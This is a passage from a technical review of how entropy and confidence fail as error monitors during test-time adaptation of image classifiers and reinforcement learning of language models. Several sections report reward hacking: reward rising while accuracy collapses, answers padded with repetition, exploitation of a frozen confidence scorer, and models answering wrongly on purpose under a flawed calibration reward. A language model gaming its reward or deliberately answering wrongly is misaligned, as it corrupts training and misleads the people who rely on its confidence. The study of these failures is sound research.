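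The pattern fails for some shifts. Under one kind of image noise, models with 92% to 95% accuracy on clean images scored from 10% to 50%. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation restored the pattern. They tested seven adaptation methods on more than 30 network designs. In the four cases with the weakest trends, the line explained at most 40% of the variation before adaptation and nearly all of it afterwards.

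A simple theoretical model offers a partial explanation. In it, the line is exact if a shift only stretches or shrinks the data's class averages and spread without changing their directions. Before adaptation, the similarity between these directions for clean and noisy images, measured at the input to the networks' final layer, was 0.69 for the averages and 0.75 for the spread, where 1 means identical directions. After adaptation, both were above 0.97. Adaptation therefore seems to turn a complicated shift into a change of scale.

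The estimates became much more accurate on most datasets. The errors below, in percentage points, are for one version of the method before and after adaptation with TENT.

| Dataset | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Average confidence after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 5.9 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR100-C | 7.2 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 4.6 | 12.7 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 13.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
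| Wildlife photographs | 2.8 | 3.0 | 28.0 |

The line can be reliable even when accuracy remains poor. On one corruption of ImageNet-C, accuracy after adaptation was still about 40 points lower than on clean images, but the models still fell on the line. The same relation helps engineers choose settings for adaptation. On the tissue slides, the model with the best accuracy on familiar data was, on average, within 0.6 points of the best available. The model chosen by entropy was 32 points worse than the best.

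This method needs more than AETTA does, because it requires a pool of models and data from the original distribution, with labels to measure accuracy on that data. Kim and colleagues found that 5% of the original data gave nearly the same precision as all of it. The method worked best for networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics from the current data, because adaptation can correct much of the shift by updating those statistics. The trends were weaker in networks without such layers and when adaptation changed only the final classifier.

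There is also less evidence for models that collapse. Kim and colleagues tested only one method, SAR, on vision transformers, which lack batch normalisation, because the other methods tend to make such networks collapse.

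## What happens to entropy when updates are designed to lower it?

Many methods for adapting a deployed model train it to lower its own entropy, so the entropy used to monitor it can fall even while errors increase. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most of the others build on.

### One step of Tent

Tent changes only a network's normalisation layers. Each of these layers first rescales a feature x to x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. It then outputs γx̄ + β, where γ and β are a learned scale and shift. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and Tent freezes all the other weights. It handles each incoming batch, usually 64 or 128 images, in four steps:

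1. Calculate μ and σ from the batch, replacing the values from training.
2. Make the predictions, which the system uses as its answers.
3. Calculate the average entropy of these predictions.
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers this average.

The update comes after the predictions, so it affects only the next batch. None of the steps uses a label.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it was informative before adaptation. On distorted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were right more often, and stronger distortion raised both the entropy and the loss. Minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. They tried to prevent this by optimising whole batches of predictions that share the same γ and β.

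Tent often reduces error. On ImageNet-C, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10-C, most of the improvement came from the first step, recalculating μ and σ, which does not use entropy. That step alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full method cut it to 14.3%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

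### An update that ignores the label

The case of two classes shows why lower entropy need not mean fewer errors. Suppose the network's raw score, or logit, is z, and the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model chooses the first class if z is positive and the second if z is negative. The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

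dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times this slope:

new z = z + η z p(1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, every step moves z further from zero without changing its sign. The formula does not include the true label. The table follows a prediction that starts at z = 1, with an unrealistically large step size of 5 to keep the table short. Log loss, unlike entropy, depends on the true label.

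| Steps | z | p | Entropy | Log loss if the first class is correct | Log loss if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 3.73 |

Over the three steps, entropy falls by 80% whichever class is correct. If the prediction is wrong, its log loss nearly triples. An alarm that flags entropy above 0.3 would flag the prediction at first but stop after the second step, whether or not the prediction is correct.

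### Why accuracy first rises and then falls

If Tent could adjust each logit separately, accuracy would never change, because no logit would cross zero. Accuracy does change because all images share γ and β, so an update driven by some images also moves the predictions for others.

The original reasoning was that confident predictions are mostly right, so reinforcing them should help. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that this was only partly true. They took a set of noisy photographs, removed the 45% that the original model classified correctly, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points when Tent used all the photographs. It rose by 7.9 points even after they removed every photograph whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses.

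They explain this by looking at the network's internal representations of the images. Lowering entropy gathers these representations into tighter clusters. At first, the clusters stay close to the representations of each class's training images, and the classifier separates them better. After many updates, the clusters are still tight but have moved away from the training images, and accuracy falls. In this phase, accuracy fell more when the clusters had moved further (a correlation of −0.79). The turning point varied with the data, so no single number of updates is safe for every stream.

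*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to a problem that exists before adaptation starts. A shift in the data can push the clusters of different classes together, so that the model predicts one class too often. In one experiment, a tumour detector from one hospital classified tissue samples from others, about half of which were normal. At one hospital, entropy minimisation improved the share labelled normal from 63% to 52%, but at another it raised the share from 85% to 100%. A model for ordinary photographs labelled 25.5% of foggy images as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, although only 0.2% were geysers.

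A small example shows how lowering entropy can move every prediction into the majority class. Suppose a model classifies ten images, five from each class, and adapts only a number b, initially 0, that it adds to every logit. Seven images have a logit of 1, which puts them in the first class, and three have a logit of −1, which puts them in the second. Eight of the ten predictions are correct. At first, the seven images push b up and the three push it down, each with equal force, so b rises. When b passes 1, the three images switch to the first class, and all ten then push b up. By the time b reaches 5, average entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.04 and accuracy from 80% to 50%.

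### When low entropy stops meaning accuracy

Entropy falls both when adaptation helps and when it does harm. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) observed this in *COME* when they ran Tent on photographs with artificial snow. Entropy dropped quickly, while accuracy and error detection improved briefly and then worsened until the model collapsed.

The level at which entropy settles can be equally uninformative. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on the same kind of blurred images, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of only 34.6%. The model adapted to one image at a time, which is a difficult setting.

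Long adaptation also makes a model's confidence a worse guide to which predictions are right. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C fifty times in a row without a reset. The unadapted model's error rate was 18.3%. With Tent, the error rate fell to 12.6% after one round but was 45.8% after fifty. By then, the adapted model's confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 58.3, where 50 is chance.

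Comparing the adapted model with the original worked much better. For each image, Lee and colleagues took the class that the original model had predicted and measured how much its probability had changed. This score had an AUROC of 89.4. Suppose the original model gave "cat" a probability of 0.7, and the adapted model gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.02. The adapted model is more confident, but the 0.68 drop in the probability of "cat" is a warning.

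Lee and colleagues attribute the result to how images influence one another. Correct predictions of a class produce similar updates, which reinforce each other, while wrong predictions of that class produce different updates, and their confidence tends to fall. The original model's accuracy probably contributed too. It classified 82% of the images correctly, compared with only 54% for the adapted model, so a large drop in confidence often meant that adaptation had replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. The comparison might therefore work less well if the original model were also inaccurate.

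Press and colleagues use a similar comparison to estimate the original model's accuracy on new data. They adapt the model for 1,000 steps and count how many of its predictions change, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. They then convert this count into an accuracy estimate using a curve fitted to labelled data. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points.

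### An alarm for very low entropy

The adaptation method SAR treats very low entropy as a sign of failure. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, developed it after seeing models collapse under Tent. As a model began to collapse, the size of its updates jumped and then fell almost to zero. The fall matches the two-class formula, in which p(1 − p) approaches zero as the model becomes fully confident. Entropy minimisation therefore barely updates a model that is fully confident in one answer, so it cannot reverse the collapse.

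SAR has three safeguards. It skips images whose entropy is more than 40% of the maximum, and it looks for values of γ and β where small changes have little effect on entropy. It also keeps a moving average of entropy and restores the original γ and β if the average falls below a small threshold. SAR therefore treats low entropy as a warning sign, whereas an engineer watching a frozen model would worry about high entropy.

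Niu and colleagues tested the reset separately on images that arrived in class order. With a vision transformer, it raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% under snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% under frost, and it changed nothing under the other 13 corruptions. With a different network, average accuracy was 37.0% with or without the reset. Under one corruption, that network's accuracy was 9.2% in both cases, about half of the 18.7% it achieved with no adaptation. Adaptation can therefore halve a model's accuracy without lowering its entropy enough to trigger a reset.

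A fixed threshold also worked poorly in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran SAR through 15 corruptions in a row, its accuracy fell from 50.8% on the eighth to 26.5% on the ninth, and was at most 3.1% on the last six. In the tests of AETTA, a similar entropy rule did not restore EATA's accuracy.

The right threshold also depends on the number of classes. Entropy can reach 6.9 nats with 1,000 classes but only 0.69 with two. An average of 0.2 would be unusually low for a model with 1,000 classes, but a healthy two-class model has that entropy whenever it is 95% confident. A threshold suited to many classes could therefore trigger constant resets with two, which might explain why SAR left accuracy unchanged on all three of the two-class medical datasets that Nielen and colleagues tested.

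Fixed thresholds are no better at choosing which images to learn from. Lee, Das and colleagues tried updating only on predictions with high confidence or low entropy, but most wrong predictions still passed. When they instead updated only on images where confidence in the original answer had not fallen, and added a term that encourages varied predictions, Tent's error rate stayed at 14.1% after fifty rounds.

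### Resetting on a schedule or by comparison

*RDumb* (2023) needs no entropy threshold to trigger resets because it restores the original weights after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. This limits how long errors can build up, but it also discards useful adaptation.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead checks whether the model's answers are becoming concentrated on a few classes. Like AETTA, it uses the entropy of an average over each batch, but it averages the logits rather than the probabilities. Suppose there are four classes, and a model assigns each of four images to a different class with high confidence. Each prediction has an entropy near zero, but the batch has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum. If the model gives all four images the same answer, the batch entropy is also near zero. Batch entropy can therefore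 reveal a collapse that can't be seen in the entropy of individual predictions.

The ASR method triggers a reset when a batch's concentration rises above its moving average. It resets only the layers nearest the output, and resets more of them when concentration is further above that average. In a difficult test, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

The table shows accuracy in percent on a benchmark where image distortions gradually blend into one another over millions of images. ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain or repetitive images.

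| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

Even RDumb's fixed schedule greatly improved ETA and beat SAR at every level. But a fixed schedule can be badly timed. When Lim and colleagues made each distortion last a random length of time, RDumb lowered the accuracy of ROID, another adaptation method, from 16.5% to 16.0% at the hard level, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

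Like AETTA, ASR can't distinguish a collapsed model from a stream that really contains few classes. Its moving average adapts to a stream that is always unbalanced, but a sudden run of similar images can still trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that such a reset does little harm, because learning from that batch would bias the model anyway. In one experiment, a more sensitive rule caused more false alarms and improved accuracy. This is a good argument for resetting, but it also makes an alarm weak evidence of rising errors. An engineer would still need something else, such as labelled data, to know the error rate.

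### Preventing collapse

Other methods try to prevent collapse from the start. Their main experiments mostly measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether entropy still works as a monitoring signal.

Nielen and colleagues' method, DSBR, reduces the influence of the class the model predicts most often. It divides each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted class. In the ten-image example, the seven majority images would each have a weight of 1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.71, and the other three would each have a weight of 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67. The opposing pushes would then cancel, and b would stay at 0.

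On the tissue samples, DSBR raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, compared with 87.9% for Tent. Tent's average includes a substantial share of hospital pairs for which its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. DSBR did not collapse for any pair. DSBR did less well when photographs arrived in class order, because recent predictions then poorly represent the stream as a whole. In that test, DSBR with a vision transformer reached 56.2% at best, while ROID reached 86.4%.

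*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same failure in models that divide an image into object and background. If one class dominates the predictions, entropy minimisation can spread it over the whole image. The proposed remedy is again to balance the classes.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, add a small linear layer just before the classifier. The classifier then makes two predictions from the same features, one directly and one through the new layer. The direct prediction is the model's answer. Training minimises

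entropy of the prediction through the new layer + difference between the two predictions.

The difference term sends no updates back through the direct prediction, which serves as a reference for the other. The new layer initially changes nothing, but during training it absorbs many of the shortcuts to low entropy, such as making all the logits larger or favouring one class. These shortcuts make the two predictions differ, which raises the loss.

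The loss would still reach zero if the model collapsed and both predictions gave the same answer with full confidence, so the protection against collapse depends on how training proceeds. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training settles at an entropy above zero. In an experiment on brightened photographs, entropy levelled off above zero as predicted, while under Tent it fell almost to zero.

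ZeroSiam averaged 52.9% accuracy across five networks on images presented in class order, compared with 30.9% for Tent and 29.0% without adaptation. It reached 52.0% even when the networks adapted only to images they had initially misclassified. But entropy that stays above zero may still be uninformative, because it could be equally low for right and wrong predictions. The main experiments do not test whether it is.

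COME, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, comes closest to protecting the signal. It lets the model assign some of its belief to "don't know" and keeps this share close to the original model's. To do this in practice, it does not let updates lower entropy just by making all the logits larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits confidence, but the limit is very loose. With ten classes, it allows a confidence of 99.96% even when the original model was as uncertain as possible, so the case for COME rests on its experiments.

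Those experiments measured both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty identified errors. The last column below shows the share of correct predictions that an alarm would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| Tent | 52.8% | 70.1% |
| Tent with COME | 61.2% | 66.5% |

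Tent made the model more accurate but made its uncertainty slightly less useful for finding errors. COME improved both, although an alarm based on its uncertainty would still flag two thirds of the correct predictions. When the test data also included objects from unknown classes, ordinary entropy minimisation left the model almost equally confident about right answers, wrong answers and unknown objects. COME separated the three groups better.

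COME does not remove the need for resets. Lim and colleagues ran long-run tests on a different network and found that adding COME to ETA lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 6.3% at the easy level. Adding COME to ROID lowered accuracy to about 0.1% at every level.

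## Does a language model's confidence stay informative through reinforcement learning?

Developers sometimes reward language models for confident answers, much as they train some image classifiers to minimise the entropy of their own predictions. More often, they reward correct answers. Both kinds of training can raise confidence much faster than accuracy, though one might expect rewarding correctness to keep the two in line.

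A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token it could write next. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to measure its confidence in an answer:

- Token probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Some researchers use only the tokens of the final answer.
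- Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match when the model attempts the same question several times.
- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer.

These measures can differ. If a model answers "42" in all ten attempts and says each time that it is 60% sure, its agreement is 100% and its stated confidence is 60%.

Confidence can become a worse guide to accuracy even before reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that token probabilities are usually well calibrated after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training worsens their calibration. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) tested versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, saved at successive points in training. The first versions were cautious and fairly well calibrated.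 In later phases, confidence kept rising while calibration got worse, especially on data that differed from the training data.

### Confidence as the reward

Two kinds of reward can be computed without knowing the correct answers. With a majority-vote reward, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. An entropy reward is higher when the model's token predictions have lower entropy, much like Tent's objective for images.

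He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what such rewards do. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best new model again multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). If the majority answer has a share p of the responses, its new share p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

The formula doesn't contain the correct answer. In the table, β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40. The last column assumes that the majority answer is wrong and that the correct answer starts with a share of 0.30.

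| Updates | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 3% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so a monitor that tracks agreement can't distinguish them. Real training takes smaller steps than these, but the majority answer's share keeps growing as long as that answer stays the same.

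He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a majority-vote reward on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, its accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of the same model trained on correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings of five confidence rewards, and nearly every combination eventually degraded. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

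The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of token probabilities made the model's answers too brief, because every additional token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more slowly, as did self-certainty, which rewards token distributions far from uniform.

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong.

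*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a training run with majority-vote rewards in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Several methods delay such a collapse without using outside information, but they can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues found that the model's stability depended on the number of training problems. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Accuracy stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much.

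However, training can be stable even when the signal is uninformative. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, and agreement among the model's answers was still growing. Yet accuracy improved on two other sets of problems. So agreement on the training problems was misleading about both the model's accuracy on them and its general ability.

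The time until collapse also varies between models. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps, and models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Measuring it took less than a fifth of the computation of that training. By their definition, finding this point requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not. Initial entropy was a poor substitute, because the version with higher entropy collapsed sooner in both model families they compared.

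Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of training-set size. If training sharpened each problem separately, the model would become confident in a different answer to each one. But problems share parameters, and in extreme cases a collapsed model gives the same answer to all of them. Ding studies problems with two possible answers, where the logit for problem i is

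zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The number uᵢ affects only problem i, while v pushes every problem towards the same answer, with strength λ. When there are N problems, each uᵢ receives 1/N of the training signal, but v receives some from every problem. With more problems, individual answers take longer to become firm, so v has more time to grow and overturn them. The critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ². In one set of simulations it was about 536, and in runs with many more problems than that, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance.

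Ding then trained a small network to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version designed so that it could not favour one answer across all inputs never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added a parameter that allowed this. Predictions of collapse based on the network's initial state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

Rewarding variety across each batch stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were confident and evenly balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the task. This case is difficult for AETTA and ASR because they look for predictions concentrated on a few answers.

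*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of majority voting. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own update causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so wrong labels do little harm unless errors on many problems push the model in the same direction. In five models, the errors did not do this, and the majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates from correct answers, within measurement error. This is compatible with Ding's account, in which the damage comes from errors that push the model in a shared direction. However, the result concerns individual updates, and training on correct answers still ended with higher accuracy.

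In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels directly. Majority-vote training collapsed, but it stayed stable when they left out the problems whose majority answer was wrong. They then supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems. Choosing those problems at random or by the distribution of the model's answers did not prevent collapse, but choosing the ones where a correct label would change the update most did. Measuring that change requires the correct labels, so they trained classifiers to predict it from the model's responses and internal activations.

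### Confidence from another model

Another option is to reward responses to which a separate model assigns high probability. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses the log-probability that a frozen verifier model gives to each token of the response. Gorbett and Shirazi trained several small language models this way and had two larger ones judge the results. The trained models beat their original versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. One pretrained model scored 71.4% with this reward and 58.0% when it was rewarded for its own low entropy instead.

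A model can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but it can still do so by imitating the verifier's style. An error to which the verifier assigns a high probability will also earn a high reward, much as errors shared by a reward-model ensemble do. Gorbett and Shirazi did not observe such drift, but they did not test long training runs. Freezing the evaluator may not prevent exploitation either. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model began exploiting a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that updated along with the model lasted for 150 steps.

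He and colleagues had better results on a task where checking is much easier than solving. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and then judge whether its own solution was correct. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200 but recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

### Rewards for correct answers

For problems with known answers, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. This avoids rewarding a wrong majority, but it still gives the model no reason to express doubt. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two kinds of question, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If it answers A with probability q, its average reward is

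0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The reward is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. Its samples then agree completely, but it is wrong on 40% of the questions. Supervised training with log loss would instead favour q = 0.6, which is calibrated.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of training on three sizes of Qwen3 model. Its reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the smallest model's results, with confidence measured by the probability of the answer token. The moderation test uses a different dataset from the one the model trained on.

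| Training | Commonsense questions: accuracy | Calibration error | New moderation data: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.9 | 74.9% | 23.0 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 11.9 |
| GRPO | 73.7% | 24.4 | 79.8% | 20.2 |

GRPO seems to improve calibration slightly, but this is mostly because accuracy rose, as the confidence values hardly changed. When confidence is always close to 1, the calibration error is almost the same as the error rate, which was 26.3% for GRPO on the commonsense questions.

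The comparison is slightly uneven because the supervised models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues consider this difference part of the explanation. A reasoning model has usually stated its decision before it writes its answer, so the final token has a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that supervised training gave Qwen3-4B calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and preference training worsened its calibration. But *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted highly confident errors at successive stages of one training recipe, and supervised fine-tuning raised them from 63 to 258. Preference training and reinforcement learning made the problem worse.

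Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on maths problems. On a difficult competition exam, its average confidence rose from 0.88 to more than 0.98, so its average uncertainty (one minus confidence) fell by over 80%. Its error rate fell by only about a fifth, from 73% to 58%. An engineer who used the drop in uncertainty to estimate the drop in errors would have greatly overestimated it.

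### A flaw in GRPO

The algorithm can also cause overconfidence even when the reward favours calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the predictions in a group are 0.80 and half are 0.95. If the event happens, the 0.95 predictions earn 0.17 more. If it doesn't, they earn 1.39 less. On average they do worse:

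0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.14.

After the division, though, the better half of the group always scores +1 and the worse half −1, no matter how large the difference was. This removes the large penalty for being confidently wrong, so the 0.95 predictions now average 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and GRPO reinforces them.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. PPO, another common algorithm, subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward without dividing, and its error was 0.005. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.038 with PPO. GRPO harmed ranking much less than calibration, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72 for PPO.

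Removing the division fixes this problem only if the reward already favours calibration. In the example with answers A and B, the reward depends only on correctness, so always answering A would still be the best strategy under PPO.

### Does the ranking survive?

If a model's confidence still ranks its answers well, engineers with some labelled data can recalibrate it. Ma and colleagues measured how well confidence ranked answers, and how overconfident the model was, before and after GRPO. Their measure of overconfidence counts only groups of predictions where confidence exceeds accuracy. The figures below are averages over five maths and three coding benchmarks.

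| Task and form of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Maths, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Code | 44.2% → 51.4% | 0.339 → 0.287 | 0.314 → 0.339 | 0.698 → 0.767 |

After reinforcement learning, token probabilities on maths problems were more overconfident but only slightly worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On code, they were also more overconfident, but their ranking improved. Stated confidence was a weak signal of correctness before training and barely better than chance afterwards.

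Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a similar contrast after training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, but the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Answer probability was not reliable across tasks, however. When the model was trained on maths problems instead, answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.52 on maths.

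### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues propose adding stated confidence to the reward. Their method, RLCR, gives an answer with stated confidence q the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by stating its true chance of success and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

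Giving the second term too much weight can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. If the term counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right would receive on average 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 for its best answer with calibrated confidence, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions on the reward that rule this out, and reports that models did answer wrongly on purpose in training when the reward violated them. RLCR's original reward meets the conditions.

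The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA and tested on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

| Method | HotpotQA: calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
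| Correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was about as accurate as training with the correctness reward on HotpotQA and slightly more accurate on the other datasets. Its confidence ranked answers about as well on those datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times larger. An alarm threshold set on HotpotQA would therefore be unreliable on the other datasets, although answers given with low confidence would still be more likely to be wrong. After training on maths, the ranking transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects.

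Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. In an overconfident model, updates that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence, while updates that improve calibration lower it. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and separately rewards the tokens that state the confidence for matching a mixture of the answer's correctness and the model's success rate on the question. Across the five maths benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

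The conflict explains only part of that gap in accuracy. Ordinary GRPO scored 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so RLCR itself may lower accuracy by closer to one point. DCPO's reward penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, does not guarantee calibration. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time and can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If both parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for correct answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Always stating 0.85 minimises the average penalty, because that is the target 70% of the time. The experiments show good calibration anyway, but they tested maths models only on maths and coding models only on code.

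*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement between answers instead of stated confidence. It rewards agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones, whereas a majority-vote reward favours agreement whether the answers are correct or not. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measures a model's confidence without asking it for a percentage, and reports that both accuracy and calibration improved on maths and code.

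### Confidence stuck at a few values

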